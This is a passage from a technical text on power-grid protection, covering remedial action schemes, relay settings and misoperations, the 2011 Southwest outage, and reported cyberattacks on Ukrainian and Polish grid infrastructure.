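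Control rooms generally have no tool to calculate how much fast reactive reserve they need. Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha propose one that compares the speed of each control with the delay of each relay. They assume that a STATCOM, an electronic device that supplies or absorbs reactive power, starts to act after 20 milliseconds. A power plant takes 100 milliseconds to start responding to a new reactive-power instruction, and a manually switched reactor takes 30 seconds. The relays in their study wait up to one second.

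In one simulation on a 39-bus grid, the loss of a large load pushed voltage at one plant above its relay's pickup. The relay tripped the plant after 0.16 seconds, and nine more plants then tripped. When plants absorbed an extra 48 MVAr of reactive power, voltage fell, the first relay reset 28 milliseconds before its delay ran out, and none of the ten plants tripped. Across 108 events on four test grids, there were 1,363 plant trips without any response. The calculated responses prevented all trips in the two seconds after each event, provided that relays waited at least 0.16 seconds before tripping and reset at their pickup voltage.

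Each plant's own reactive-power control was the most effective reserve, because the reactive power it absorbs also flows through the plant's transformer and lowers voltage at the relay. The Spanish solar plants that ran at a fixed power factor were therefore well placed to help. The calculation depends on accurate relay data. A reset level 2% below the pickup, or a small error in the voltage at the relay, can change the required reserve as much as the relay's delay does. If a relay trips instantly, as some did in Spain, no control can respond in time, and the only remedies are to change the setting or keep voltage lower beforehand.

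## Remedial action schemes

A remedial action scheme (RAS) disconnects healthy equipment to protect the rest of the grid, for example by tripping a power plant so that a distant line does not overload. By contrast, a relay that trips on high current or voltage usually disconnects the equipment it protects. A RAS lets operators send more power over lines than would otherwise be safe. According to WECC, RAS have become more common mainly because they are usually cheaper and quicker to build than a major line or power plant.

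### The definition and its exclusions

The present North American definition took effect on 1 April 2017. On the same date, under a change that FERC had approved in June 2016, the older term "special protection system" took on the same meaning. A RAS is a scheme that detects predetermined system conditions and automatically takes corrective action, such as adjusting or tripping generation, tripping load or reconfiguring the grid. Fourteen exclusions follow. They leave out, among other things:

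- relays that detect faults and isolate the faulted equipment;
- under-frequency and under-voltage load shedding by separate local relays;
- power-swing blocking, out-of-step tripping and automatic reclosing;
- relays that disconnect a line or transformer to save it from its own overload;
- automatic switching of reactors and capacitors that operators would otherwise switch by hand;
- generator governors and automatic generation control.

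A scheme that trips a generator to unload an overloaded line is a remedial action scheme (RAS), but a relay that trips the line itself is not. Load shedding run by a central controller usually counts as a RAS. The automatic reactor switching that the Iberian panel recommended would mostly fall outside the definition. The distinction matters because a RAS has to go through its own review and testing. Many engineers use a broader term, system integrity protection scheme, which includes ordinary load shedding.

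Henneberg and Erwin, in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, count 552 remedial action schemes in North America, using figures from 2013 and 2016. Just over half were in the west, where long lines connect distant power stations to cities. Aminifar, Brancaccio and colleagues, in *Use of Advanced Technologies to Support System Integrity Protection Schemes*, report that 66% of the western schemes protect a local area, 27% protect a wide area, and the other 7% are "safety nets", which are meant to limit damage from extreme events.

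### Events, parameters and responses

Suppose a power plant exports 1,800 MW over two equal lines, so each carries 900 MW. Each line has an emergency rating of 1,000 MW, the most it may carry for a limited time after an outage. Breakers can disconnect the plant's generation in blocks of 100 MW. If one line opens, the other has to carry all 1,800 MW, so a RAS trips 800 MW of generation.

WECC distinguishes schemes by what triggers them:

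| Type | Trigger | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Event-based | Direct detection of an outage or fault | Breaker contacts show that a line has opened, and the scheme trips 800 MW |
| Parameter-based | A sudden change in power, angle or another quantity | The flow on one line jumps by 900 MW, and the scheme trips 800 MW |
| Response-based | The measured condition of the grid, checked again after each action | A line stays above 1,000 MW, and the scheme trips 100 MW at a time until the overload ends |

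Event-based and parameter-based schemes carry out a planned action without checking the result, so they suit stability problems, where there is no time to check. Most of these schemes combine event and parameter triggers. A response-based scheme can match its action more closely to the disturbance, but it is usually too slow to prevent generators from losing synchronism after a severe fault. If the scheme in the example waited five seconds between blocks, it would take more than half a minute to remove 800 MW, a delay that an overloaded line can often tolerate.

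### From arming to action

A typical scheme goes through five steps.

1. **Arming.** Before any outage, the scheme or an operator decides whether it should be ready to act and how much it should trip. The decision usually depends on line flows, generation or load. In the example, the scheme arms itself whenever exports exceed 1,000 MW and selects enough blocks to cover the excess.
2. **Detection.** Devices at both ends of each line watch for an outage.
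3. **Logic.** A controller matches the outage and the arming level to an action, often by looking them up in a table.
4. **Communication.** The controller sends trip signals to the sites that have to act.
5. **Action.** Breakers disconnect generators or customers. Other schemes lower a plant's output, switch capacitors, change the flow on a direct-current link or connect a braking resistor, which absorbs power from generators that are speeding up.

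An open line can be hard to detect. A contact inside a breaker shows whether the breaker is open, but a maintenance crew may isolate the breaker with separate switches and then close it for a test. The contact then indicates a closed breaker on a path that cannot carry current. Low current is another sign of an open line, but the threshold must be above the small current that an energised line draws by itself and below the lowest normal flow. On a short or lightly used line, these two values may be close. Current in a breaker's trip coil gives the earliest warning, but it stops once the breaker has opened, so the scheme then needs another indication.

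WECC advises designers to ensure a lost or noisy communication channel cannot cause a false trip. This favours security over dependability, since a lost channel may then prevent a necessary trip. A second channel over a different route reduces that risk.

For a stability problem, the steps after arming must finish within a few cycles. An illustrative budget allows one cycle for the line relay, one for its signal to reach the controller, half a cycle for the controller's logic, one for the signal to reach the plant and two for the plant's breaker to open. The total is 5.5 cycles, or 92 milliseconds at 60 Hz. A round trip through the energy management system (EMS) takes at least four seconds, or 240 cycles, far too slow to keep generators in step.

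### Arming from the control centre

Arming can take longer because it happens before the disturbance. It also tends to need measurements from several stations, which the EMS already collects, so the EMS often does the calculation. Depending on the scheme, the EMS either sends the result straight to the controllers or recommends a setting to a dispatcher, who does the arming. The dispatcher may also choose between options, such as tripping customers at one station or another. WECC suggests keeping a lookup table in case the EMS calculation is unavailable.

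A scheme armed in this way acts independently of the control centre during a disturbance, but the amount it trips depends on the last data it received. A delay of one scan rarely matters. If the sun comes out and the plant's exports rise by 1 MW per second, a reading four seconds old is only 4 MW too low. But if the reading freezes at 1,500 MW while exports keep rising at that rate, it is 300 MW too low after five minutes.

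Comparing the flow at both ends of a line can reveal a bad reading. Two independent sets of meters can do the same, but the designer has to decide what the scheme does when they disagree. Arming for the higher reading protects the line but may trip too much generation.

Ordinary maintenance can also interfere with a remedial action scheme. WECC warns that a routine update of the EMS database can change a scheme's arming, trigger it or disable it. Where the EMS also runs the tripping logic, a technician who disconnects one wire from a breaker's status input may set off the scheme. In an ordinary monitoring system, disconnecting that wire would only put a wrong symbol on a screen.

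### How a RAS becomes part of the limit

Without a RAS, the N-1 rule limits the plant's exports to 1,000 MW, because either line must be able to carry the whole flow alone:

export ≤ 1,000 MW

With a scheme that can trip up to 800 MW, the condition becomes

export − generation tripped ≤ 1,000 MW

and the limit rises to 1,800 MW. If each extra megawatt-hour saves $30, as in the earlier example of a corridor to a city, the scheme is worth up to $24,000 an hour. Dispatch software will use all 800 MW whenever it saves money.

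The next table shows what happens if one line opens while the plant is exporting 1,800 MW. Heating is proportional to the square of the current, and the last column assumes constant voltage.

| State of the scheme | Generation tripped | Load on the remaining line | Heating compared with the emergency rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 800 MW | 100% | 1.0 times |
| One 100 MW block fails to trip | 700 MW | 110% | 1.2 times |
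| Armed from a bad reading of 1,500 MW | 500 MW | 130% | 1.7 times |
| Fails completely | 0 | 180% | 3.2 times |

At 130% of the line's rating, operators may have several minutes to reduce the plant's output before the line sags too far, but at 180% they may have no time. The basic test in PRC-023, the rule on relays and heavy loads, requires only that a line's relays not trip at loads up to 150% of its rating. At 180%, a relay could therefore open the second line, and the grid would lose all 1,800 MW instead of 800 MW.

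Before the first line opens, the system appears normal, with both lines at 90% of their emergency rating and the dispatch satisfying the N-1 rule as long as the scheme works. The N-1 calculation already includes the 800 MW of tripping, so it is no longer spare margin. An operator could instead install the same scheme and keep the limit at 1,000 MW. The scheme would then be a backup for unusual events, such as a plant exceeding its schedule, and its failure would matter only during such an event.

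A response-based second stage would help with the bad reading. After the main scheme tripped 500 MW, the second stage would measure 1,300 MW on the remaining line and trip three more blocks. It would need its own measurement of the line, and it would act too late if the problem were instability rather than overheating.

### When one component fails

The standard for these schemes, PRC-012-2, requires designers to plan for both failure to operate and false operation (NERC, *Remedial Action Schemes*, 2023). If one component fails when the scheme should operate, the grid must still meet the performance requirements for the event the scheme was built for. If one component causes a false operation, the grid must remain stable, without cascading outages or violations of equipment ratings and voltage limits.

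Duplicating equipment is the most common way to meet the first requirement, but the standard does not require it. A scheme can instead arm more than necessary. In the example, it could arm 900 MW so that it would still trip 800 MW if one breaker failed to open. This costs less than duplicating every communication link, but it disconnects an extra 100 MW when every breaker works. Tripping too much can cause other problems, such as high voltage after excessive load shedding.

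Over-arming can also stop working as the grid changes, even if the hardware passes every test. NERC gives the example of a scheme that trips customers. If demand at the selected sites grows, a false operation may disconnect more load than the grid can tolerate. If demand falls at some sites, the failure of one large site may leave too little load to trip.

Duplicate controllers can select different amounts to trip, so WECC recommends an alarm for any mismatch and written instructions for operators. Neither duplication nor two-of-three voting helps if every controller receives the same wrong measurement. WECC accepts some shared parts, including a station battery if separately fused circuits feed the two schemes and an alarm monitors the battery.

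### Limits on tripping, and schemes that interact

Tripping a plant relieves a line but leaves the whole grid short of power. WECC's design guide therefore advises that a RAS in the west should not trip more generation than the largest loss the interconnection is designed to withstand, unless the scheme also sheds load to match the excess. A larger, unmatched loss could set off under-frequency load shedding across the region.

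The limit has to account for schemes that operate together. Suppose the limit were 2,740 MW, the figure Dong and colleagues used in their study of inertia in the west. Two schemes that each trip 1,500 MW would be acceptable separately, but a wildfire that triggered both would remove 3,000 MW. Schemes may also rely on the same plant. If one scheme has already tripped a generator, another designed to trip the same generator will remove less power than intended.

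A RAS can also affect ordinary relays, because switching lines or tripping synchronous machines changes the fault current. This may disrupt the coordination of overcurrent relays or leave a distance relay with too little current to operate. For schemes that trip plants in sequence, WECC suggests considering inverter-based plants for tripping before conventional ones, which would keep more inertia and fault current available on the grid.

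WECC expects schemes triggered by the opening of a line to keep working well as inverters become more common. Schemes triggered by fault detection may become slower or less reliable, because inverters supply less fault current. A charging battery may also worsen an overload that it would relieve by discharging. Its owner and the grid operator have to decide whether a RAS should disconnect the battery or keep it available and change its output.

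### The Pacific Southwest outage of September 2011

On 8 September 2011, two automatic schemes in southern California worked as their owners had set them and helped turn the loss of one line into an outage for about 2.7 million customers (FERC and NERC joint inquiry, 2012).

The afternoon was hot, and San Diego was importing much of its power, some from Arizona over a 500 kV line and some from the north over five 230 kV lines near the San Onofre nuclear plant. A weaker network belonging to the Imperial Irrigation District, a utility east of San Diego, ran between these routes.

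The San Onofre separation scheme was designed to open all five northern lines if their combined current stayed above 8,000 A, or about 3,100 MW. The other scheme was on the S Line, a 230 kV line between Imperial's network and a substation that San Diego also used. If too much power flowed into Imperial's network, the scheme first tripped generators in Mexico and then opened the line.

At 15:27:39, the 500 kV line tripped after a technician in Arizona missed a step while isolating a capacitor bank. Its power moved to the other routes:

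| Time | What happened next | Current on the five northern lines |
|---|---|---|
| 15:32:10 | An overloaded transformer tripped in Imperial's network, followed by lines, generators and customers | Rose from about 6,700 to 7,200 A |
| 15:35:40–15:37:41 | More transformers and a small power plant tripped around Yuma, Arizona, and in Imperial's network | About 7,800 A |
| 15:37:55 | A zone 3 relay tripped a 161 kV line | About 8,400 A |
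| 15:37:58 | The S Line scheme tripped 432 MW of generation in Mexico | About 9,500 A |
| 15:38:02 | The S Line scheme opened the S Line | About 8,700 A |
| 15:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme opened all five lines | Zero |

San Diego, part of Baja California and the Yuma area then formed an electrical island with far too little generation. Every stage of load shedding operated, but generators were tripping at the same time. In Baja California, the relays shed 512 MW of load while about 590 MW of generation disconnected. The whole island lost power within 17 seconds. San Onofre's two nuclear units were still connected to the grid to the north, but they also shut down because their turbine controls reacted to the sudden acceleration.

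The S Line scheme was meant to protect a transformer, but the transformer was carrying only 38% of its normal rating when the scheme operated, and its own relay would not have tripped below 178%. By tripping the Mexican generators, the scheme removed power that San Diego was using and increased the flow on the northern lines. In the inquiry's simulation, opening the S Line without tripping the generators reduced the current to about 7,730 A. Imperial would still have lost power, but San Diego probably would not have. Because that current is only 3% below the trigger level, the simulation is stronger evidence that the generator trip did harm than that San Diego would have kept its power.

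The problem with the S Line scheme was the order of its actions. Disabling the scheme would not have been enough, because the current would have stayed above 8,000 A. Imperial had supplied the settings without studying how they would work with its own transformer relays. It had also added a transformer since the scheme was built, and the inquiry questioned whether the scheme was still needed.

Southern California Edison had never studied how its San Onofre separation scheme would affect the wider grid. WECC's rules at the time classed the scheme as a safety net, and Edison believed that such schemes needed no study. The S Line scheme was classed as local, so it received no periodic assessment either. According to the inquiry's simulations, San Diego would have kept its power if the San Onofre scheme had not operated. A false operation of that scheme on a normal day could also have caused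 a voltage collapse in San Diego if demand was high enough.

California's grid operator had an alarm for the northern lines' 2,500 MW limit and thought it had 30 minutes to reduce the flow, but no one was monitoring the RAS's 8,000 A trigger. San Diego's utility estimated that it could have disconnected about 240 MW of load within two and a half minutes, but nobody told it to. A RAS can therefore create a limit that matters more than the one on the operator's screen, and dispatch software will not account for that limit unless somebody enters it.

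### Reviews and tests

PRC-012-2 closed some of the gaps that the outage exposed. A reliability coordinator, which oversees a large part of the grid, must approve each new or substantially changed scheme. It has four months to review the scheme, including its interactions with other schemes and relays. Planners must then re-examine every scheme at least every five years. According to Texas RE (2025), the deadline for the first round was 1 January 2026, more than 14 years after the outage.

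After a scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should, its owners have 120 days to analyse what happened. They have six months to produce a plan for correcting any defect. They must also test each scheme every six years, or every twelve if the coordinator has designated it as "limited impact", meaning that its failure or false operation cannot contribute to a cascade, instability or a voltage collapse. These schemes are also exempt from the single-component rules.

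When the standard took effect, local schemes that WECC had already reviewed received this label automatically. WECC had once classified the S Line scheme as local, so the label deserves some scepticism. The five-year evaluation has to confirm that the label still applies.

Owners can test a scheme in sections, and a correct operation during a real event counts as a test of the parts that operated. NERC acknowledges that some regions used to test every year or two and describes the longer intervals as a compromise between cost and the risk of hidden failures. A simple model shows what is at stake. If hidden failures occur at a rate of λ per year and only a test reveals them, the average chance that a scheme is broken when needed is approximately

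λT / 2

where T is the number of years between tests. With one hidden failure per hundred years, this gives 0.5% for annual tests, 3% for six-year tests and 6% for twelve-year tests. Two independent schemes, tested together every six years, would both be broken only about 0.12% of the time. Continuous monitoring improves all these figures by revealing many failures at once. The Californian utility PG&E uses time-stamped measurements from across its grid to check how its schemes performed after each event, as Aminifar and colleagues describe. Because such events are rare, it also monitors the quality of those measurements between them.

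Arming errors can go unanalysed under this system. Henneberg and Erwin explain that a scheme's failure to arm counts as a failure to operate only if an event occurs that requires action. In the example, the plant could export 1,800 MW for hours with only 500 MW armed, and the owners would have no duty under that rule to analyse the error if both lines stayed in service. Changing an arming threshold, say from 500 to 450 MW, also requires no new review if the rest of the scheme stays the same. This is useful when engineers find a better threshold, but it means that one of the most important numbers in a scheme can change without the outside scrutiny that new logic would receive.

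Five years is also a long time when dispatch can reach an unstudied operating point on any day. More frequent automated studies would help if they included remedial action schemes.

### Modelling schemes in daily operation

San Diego Gas & Electric, one of the utilities blacked out in 2011, now runs such studies every five minutes. Its software starts from the latest estimate of the grid's state and increases imports in steps. At each step it simulates the loss of major lines, works out which RAS would operate, applies their actions and checks whether voltage would collapse. Aminifar and colleagues, some of whom work for the utility, report that the software models five of the utility's own schemes and three belonging to the Mexican grid operator.

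One of the utility's schemes trips a calculated amount of generation after the loss of any of four 500 kV lines. The software repeats the calculation the scheme's controller would make. California's grid operator controls the total generation that the scheme may trip. The scheme is partly meant to prevent a Mexican scheme from operating, so engineers have designed at least these two to work together. When one of the four lines is out for maintenance, other schemes are armed to trip all the Californian generation in the area if the remaining 500 kV path fails.

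In one western example, including RAS actions in the study raised the flow at which voltage would collapse from 4,126 to 4,335 MW, a gain of 209 MW, or about 5%. This gain was calculated for one set of conditions rather than measured in operation, and operators would set the actual limit with a margin below the collapse point. Still, 200 MW is a useful amount of capacity to gain without building a line.

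Operators use these studies to determine how much power the grid can safely import, but not to choose each plant's output. A dispatch program could go further by including the condition from the worked example, with both the export and the amount to be tripped as variables. It would then find the cheapest combination, and might select different plants for tripping every few minutes. Each selection would have to reach the scheme's controllers before the new dispatch took effect. If the export rose first, the grid would briefly be in the same position as with the bad reading.

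Both approaches assume that the schemes will work as modelled. A separate run with the most important scheme disabled would show operators how much depends on it.

### Schemes, lines or margin

In *Application Considerations in System Integrity Protection Schemes (SIPS)*, Madani, Novosel and colleagues argue that the main purpose of such schemes is security, though they can also raise transfer limits. The two purposes conflict once dispatch uses the higher limit. Madani and colleagues also note that some grid operators treat generator tripping as routine, while others reject it for all but severe events. Generator tripping is easiest to justify where building lines along a second route is impractical and the plant's owner accepts the risk of disconnection.

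The economic case can be strong. If the plant in the example uses the extra 800 MW for 2,000 hours a year, it saves $48 million. Suppose that one of the lines trips once a year during those hours, and that a failure of the scheme then causes a blackout costing $1 billion. Excluding the cost of the scheme itself, the saving exceeds the expected blackout cost if the scheme fails less than 4.8% of the time. A single scheme with the 3% hidden-failure rate meets this threshold, but its expected blackout cost is still $30 million a year. Two independent schemes reduce that to about $1.2 million. These figures are invented, but they show why owners of large schemes pay for duplication and why shared arming data deserves attention, since an error in it can undo most of the benefit.

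A third line of the same size would raise the limit to 2,000 MW without a scheme, because if one line were lost, the other two could carry 1,000 MW each. It would also strengthen the plant's connection to the grid, which lengthens the critical clearing time, and it would need no detection or arming. But a line is expensive and can take many years to plan and build. Aminifar and colleagues expect wider use of advanced schemes but describe them as a complement to investment, not a substitute.

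The case for equipment is stronger for overvoltage, because a RAS usually trips plants or customers, which tends to make the problem worse. EPRI sees automatic schemes mainly as a short-term solution and almost always prefers permanent equipment that absorbs reactive power. An extreme scheme could black out the affected area or open long lines to save the rest of the grid, but EPRI considers this very risky and hard to design.

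Overloads are better suited to automatic action because conductors take minutes to heat up. German transmission operators call relieving an overload after an outage, instead of limiting the flow beforehand, "curative operation". Some of their planned "grid boosters" are large batteries for this purpose, including a 250 MW unit at Kupferzell in the south-west. When a line fails, the battery discharges on the receiving side of the bottleneck while generation on the sending side falls by the same amount. This ends the overload without leaving the grid short of power, which is the main drawback of only tripping a plant. But the battery has to keep enough energy in reserve to last until operators have rearranged the dispatch, so its owner cannot sell all its energy in the market.

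A remedial action scheme seems easiest to justify when an overload develops slowly, or when the scheme is needed only until a new line opens in a few years. It is harder to justify as a permanent source of capacity where its failure would make generators lose synchronism within a second, or where several schemes share the same plants and measurements.

Operators also have to decide what to do when part of a scheme is out of service. If one of two duplicate schemes fails, some western utilities carry on with the other, while some lower the line's limit until they have a replacement. WECC allows both. In the example, lowering the limit would cut exports from 1,800 to 1,000 MW and cost up to $24,000 an hour. It also depends on an alarm reaching the control centre and someone entering the lower limit in the dispatch software.

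## What protection shares with the control centre

A dispatch system that makes a mistake, or that an intruder controls, can change the conditions around a relay within minutes. It can overload a line, shut down the machines that supply fault current or use up the reserve needed to stop a fall in frequency. It cannot make an ordinary relay ignore a fault, because the relay operates on its own measurements and stored thresholds. To do that, an intruder would need access to the relay itself, its settings or the study used to choose them.

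| Defence | Measurement | Logic | Communication | Settings | What wrong dispatch alone can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcurrent relay | Local current | In the relay | None for a time-delayed trip | Study of load and fault current | Raise load above the pickup, or leave too little fault current to reach it |
| Distance relay | Local current and voltage | In the relay | None for the basic zones; a link to the far end for fast trips along the whole line | Line impedance and heaviest expected load | Push load into zone 3, or leave generators closer to losing step |
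| UFLS | Local frequency | In the relay | None in a fixed scheme | Regional study of load, inertia and likely shortages | Remove reserve and inertia, so frequency falls further and faster |
| RAS | Breaker positions and flows at several stations | Controllers, sometimes the EMS | Fast links throughout | Studied actions, often armed from the EMS | Make the scheme trip too much or too little |

The first three defences keep working if the control centre stops communicating. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) lists 42 events in 2024 in which companies lost some function of their EMS, none of which caused a loss of generation, lines or customers. That is good evidence about failed software, but little evidence about software that keeps running and sends wrong instructions.

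### Shared paths

Remote access is the most direct route to a relay's settings. Engineers use it to read fault records and load new settings without driving to substations, many of which have no staff. If the connection allows changes, someone with a stolen password or a faulty script can change the settings on many relays in an afternoon.

Shared data can cause a similar failure without an intruder. Relay engineers and dispatch software both need the impedance of each line and may take it from the same database. Suppose someone enters 65 ohms for the 50-ohm line in the earlier examples. A zone 1 set to 80% of the line then reaches 52 ohms, past the far end, so the relay may trip immediately for a fault on the next line. Zone 3 grows from 100 to 130 ohms, which makes a trip on heavy load more likely. A backup relay with settings from the same file has the same error.

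The wrong entry also distorts the dispatch calculation. If two identical parallel lines carry 1,000 MW together, each carries 500 MW, but the software calculates 435 MW for the one with the wrong entry. It may therefore schedule too much power on that line, whose relay has become too sensitive. Meter readings from the line would differ from the calculated flow, which gives engineers a chance to find the mistake. Larger models create more opportunities for such errors. NERC reports that losses of state estimation or contingency analysis rose from 6 in 2023 to 10 in 2024, mainly because of the parts of the models that represent neighbouring grids.

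In older substations, separate wires connect each relay to its transformers and breakers. Many newer ones send measurements and trip commands over a local data network instead. This saves a lot of copper and makes testing easier, but a failed or misconfigured network switch can affect several relays at once. Links between substations also have shared weaknesses. In 2020 the US communications regulator let new users into the 6 GHz radio band, which some utilities use for microwave links. NERC sent the industry an alert about interference in 2024, but has found no effect on the grid so far.

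Satellite time matters mostly to devices that compare measurements from different places. Some line differential relays use it to make sure that both ends measure current at the same instant. At 60 Hz, a clock error of one millisecond at one end shifts the angle of the current by 21.6°. On a healthy line carrying 1,000 A, the false difference between the two ends is

2 × 1,000 × sin(10.8°) ≈ 375 A

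which could trip a sensitive relay. If both clocks are wrong by the same amount, the error cancels. Many differential relays avoid satellites by timing messages on their own channel, but that method assumes the same delay in both directions. Overcurrent, distance and UFLS relays need only a steady internal clock.

Identical firmware (the software built into a device) is the hardest of these paths to notice. Two relays of the same model can have separate batteries, wiring and channels but still both fail on the same unusual waveform or have the same security flaw.

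### Misoperations and their causes

North American protection systems operated 19,370 times in 2024, and NERC counted 1,085 misoperations, a rate of 5.6%. That was the fewest misoperations in five years, down from 1,170 in 2020. Incorrect settings and relay failures remained the most common causes. Misoperations were more frequent in the larger disturbances, and 34 of the year's 60 reported transmission events involved at least one.

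The causes differ by region. In the west, incorrect settings accounted for 41% of misoperations in 2024 and relay failures for 14%, according to WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025). In ReliabilityFirst's region, around the Great Lakes and the mid-Atlantic, relay failures were the most common cause, with 29 of 133 cases, followed by incorrect settings, with 23. ReliabilityFirst's *2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities* attributes another 15 to "as-left errors", mistakes that technicians leave after working on equipment. The north-east had the worst trend, with misoperations up from 145 to 191, partly because of flooding and partly because some equipment misoperated again before its owner had fixed the original defect.

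More recent western figures look similar. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives a misoperation rate of 4.3% for the last three months of 2025, with 17 of 53 misoperations caused by incorrect settings. Only six were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault, so most were still false trips.

These rates count only relays that needed to operate or that operated unnecessarily. A wrong setting can go unnoticed for years until a fault or a heavy load exposes it, so the rates cannot show how many wrong settings exist.

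Setting errors also weaken the case for backup. If the chance that a relay has a bad setting is p, and errors are independent, the chance that a main relay and its backup both have one is p². If a fraction β of the errors comes from a shared file, template or study, it becomes

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 1% and β at 10%, the result is 0.108%, about eleven times the 0.01% for independent errors. Both inputs are illustrative, but even a small shared fraction adds far more to the result than independent errors that happen to coincide. A third relay with the same template would barely lower the figure.

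### Attacks on substations in Ukraine and Poland

An attacker does not have to alter relays to cause an outage. In December 2015, intruders entered the control systems of three Ukrainian distribution companies and disconnected 30 substations for three hours, as Huang, Cardenas and Baldick recount in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019). About 225,000 customers lost power. Relays do not prevent this, because operators routinely open breakers on healthy lines.

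The next attack, on 17 December 2016, hit a transmission substation in Kyiv and cut power to part of the city for over an hour. *CRASHOVERRIDE*, by the industrial security company Dragos, identifies the malware used. The malware could operate circuit breakers by sending commands in ordinary grid-control protocols. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that a separate tool could make one manufacturer's relays stop responding.

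Accounts differ on what that tool did in Kyiv. CCDCOE's *Industroyer*, a summary by a NATO-accredited research centre, states that the tool deactivated relays. Dragos was more cautious about the tool and thought the attackers had left some of the malware's functions unused. A disabled relay does no harm until there is a fault, but operators restoring supply after an attack may re-energise damaged equipment and would then need the relay.

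The attacks in Poland on 29 December 2025 damaged equipment at many more sites. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, lists wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. The attackers reached more than 30 substations that connect wind and solar plants to distribution grids. According to Digital Watch's *CERT Polska reports coordinated cyber sabotage targeting Poland’s energy infrastructure*, they damaged firmware, wiped controllers and disabled protection relays. Operators lost communication and remote control, but electricity generation and heat supply continued.

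Continued generation is weak evidence that the plants were still protected. With a plant's own relays disabled, only backup relays elsewhere could have cleared a fault there.

The substations also show how paths overlap. The distribution operator uses the same sites for its own remote monitoring and control, according to the official report quoted in Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*. The plants had different owners and equipment, but CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* found that every compromised wind-farm substation used the same make of device as both its firewall and its remote-access entry point.

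In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the campaign had also hit a second heat and power plant. The attackers reached it through a private mobile network, a route investigators had not seen attackers use before. The protection such a network offers depends on what else can connect to it, though a company that rents one may think of it as isolated.

### A simulated attack through customers' appliances

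Huang and colleagues studied an attack that bypasses both relays and control rooms. An intruder takes over internet-connected air conditioners, water heaters or car chargers and switches them all at once. *BlackIoT*, a 2018 study, had found that this could cause large blackouts in the worst cases. In its simulations, a 1% rise in demand on a model of the Polish grid caused 263 line failures that affected 86% of the load.

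Huang and colleagues suspected that the result came from how the earlier study treated protection. It disconnected any line above its rating immediately, though real lines can carry an overload for a while. Their own model covered a North American regional grid with more than 5,000 buses and worked in a loop:

1. It simulated the first seconds after the change in demand, including UFLS and the relays that disconnect generators at extreme frequencies.
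2. It calculated the resulting line flows and voltages with the full AC equations.
3. It worked out how long each overcurrent or voltage relay would take to trip.
4. It disconnected the equipment with the shortest time and went back to the first step.

Underfrequency load shedding (UFLS) removed 5% of load at 59.3 Hz, a total of 15% by 58.9 Hz and 25% by 58.3 Hz. Generators tripped after two seconds at 58 Hz, or immediately at 61.8 Hz.

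| Change in demand | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1% rise | 823 MW | Frequency fell to 59.875 Hz and no protection operated |
| 10% rise | 8,227 MW | UFLS shed 5% of load; no generators tripped and no more lines overloaded |
| 10% rise, then a fall about twice as large | Up to about 16,500 MW | Frequency settled near 61.7 Hz, with no immediate generator trips |
| 30% rise | About 24,700 MW | UFLS shed up to 25% of load, and parts of the grid ran at different frequencies |
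| 30% fall | About 24,700 MW | A quarter of generation tripped, and frequency returned close to 60 Hz |

None of the attacks caused a complete blackout. The 10% rise would require more than eight million air conditioners. Load shedding also disconnects some of the appliances the attacker controls, which makes repeated attacks harder.

In a smaller test on a nine-bus grid modelled without UFLS, a 15% rise in demand tripped every generator. When the model included UFLS, the relays shed 15% of load, all the generators stayed connected and an overloaded line returned to within its rating.

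The result for a 1% rise is the most convincing, because a grid that follows the N-1 rule already holds enough reserve to cover the loss of a large power station, about 2,700 MW in Texas. Huang and colleagues doubt that the Polish model met that rule. Data centres have since provided a rough real-world comparison. According to the American Public Power Association's (2026) summary of NERC's review of 2025, data-centre customers twice cut their demand by more than 1,000 MW, in a year when the grid performed reliably overall.

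The larger cases are less reassuring. At 61.7 Hz, frequency was only 0.1 Hz below the level for an immediate trip, and the study's settings also disconnect generators that spend 30 seconds above 61.6 Hz. When the simulation of the 30% rise ended, the frequencies of different areas had stopped moving apart but had not come back together.

### From hostile demand to hostile dispatch

A wrong dispatch instruction can produce the same kind of imbalance as a sudden change in demand, and UFLS would respond in the same way. The study is reassuring about this case, provided the grid still has its normal reserve. Dispatch also usually changes generators' output over minutes, so operators have longer to react than if millions of appliances switched on together.

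Batteries are an exception. If a quarter of the storage in Texas switched from full charging to full discharging, the balance would change by about 9,800 MW, more than in the study's 10% case. Whether a wrong instruction could do this within seconds depends on how quickly each plant's own controller allows output to change.

The study applies less well to errors that keep supply and demand equal. Huang and colleagues spread each attack evenly across the grid, so no single line is likely to be badly overloaded, whereas dispatch can move power from one place to another. In the earlier example of a corridor to a city, suppose the software has the wrong limit and raises exports from 1,000 to 1,400 MW while cutting the city's own plants by 400 MW. Frequency does not change, so UFLS does not operate. Each of the two lines carries 700 MW, below its capacity of 1,000 MW, so no overcurrent relay operates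 either. But the critical clearing time has fallen from 0.19 to 0.11 seconds, so a stuck breaker can now make the generators lose step when it would not have done so before.

Dispatch can also remove the reserve and inertia that the study assumes, and an attacker inside the control centre would know where the grid is weakest. *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022) finds that an attacker who knows the grid and its present state can mount more sophisticated demand attacks than earlier research had considered.

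Huang and colleagues' simulation could not have reproduced the cascades of August 2003 or April 2025. It leaves out distance and differential relays, and its overcurrent relays start timing only at twice a line's limit. In the 2003 blackout, a zone 3 distance relay tripped the Sammis–Star line at 120% of its rating. The model's overvoltage relays start at 1.3 per unit, while Spanish plants in April 2025 were disconnecting at around 1.1. The simulation also assumes that every relay works as intended. If 50 protection systems operated in a large disturbance, about three would misoperate at the 2024 rate, and perhaps more, because that rate comes mostly from ordinary faults.

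The study supports the fairly narrow conclusion that load shedding and generator relays can contain large, evenly spread imbalances on a grid that starts with its normal margin. A bad dispatch is most dangerous when it removes that margin before an ordinary fault occurs.

### Defences and what they cost

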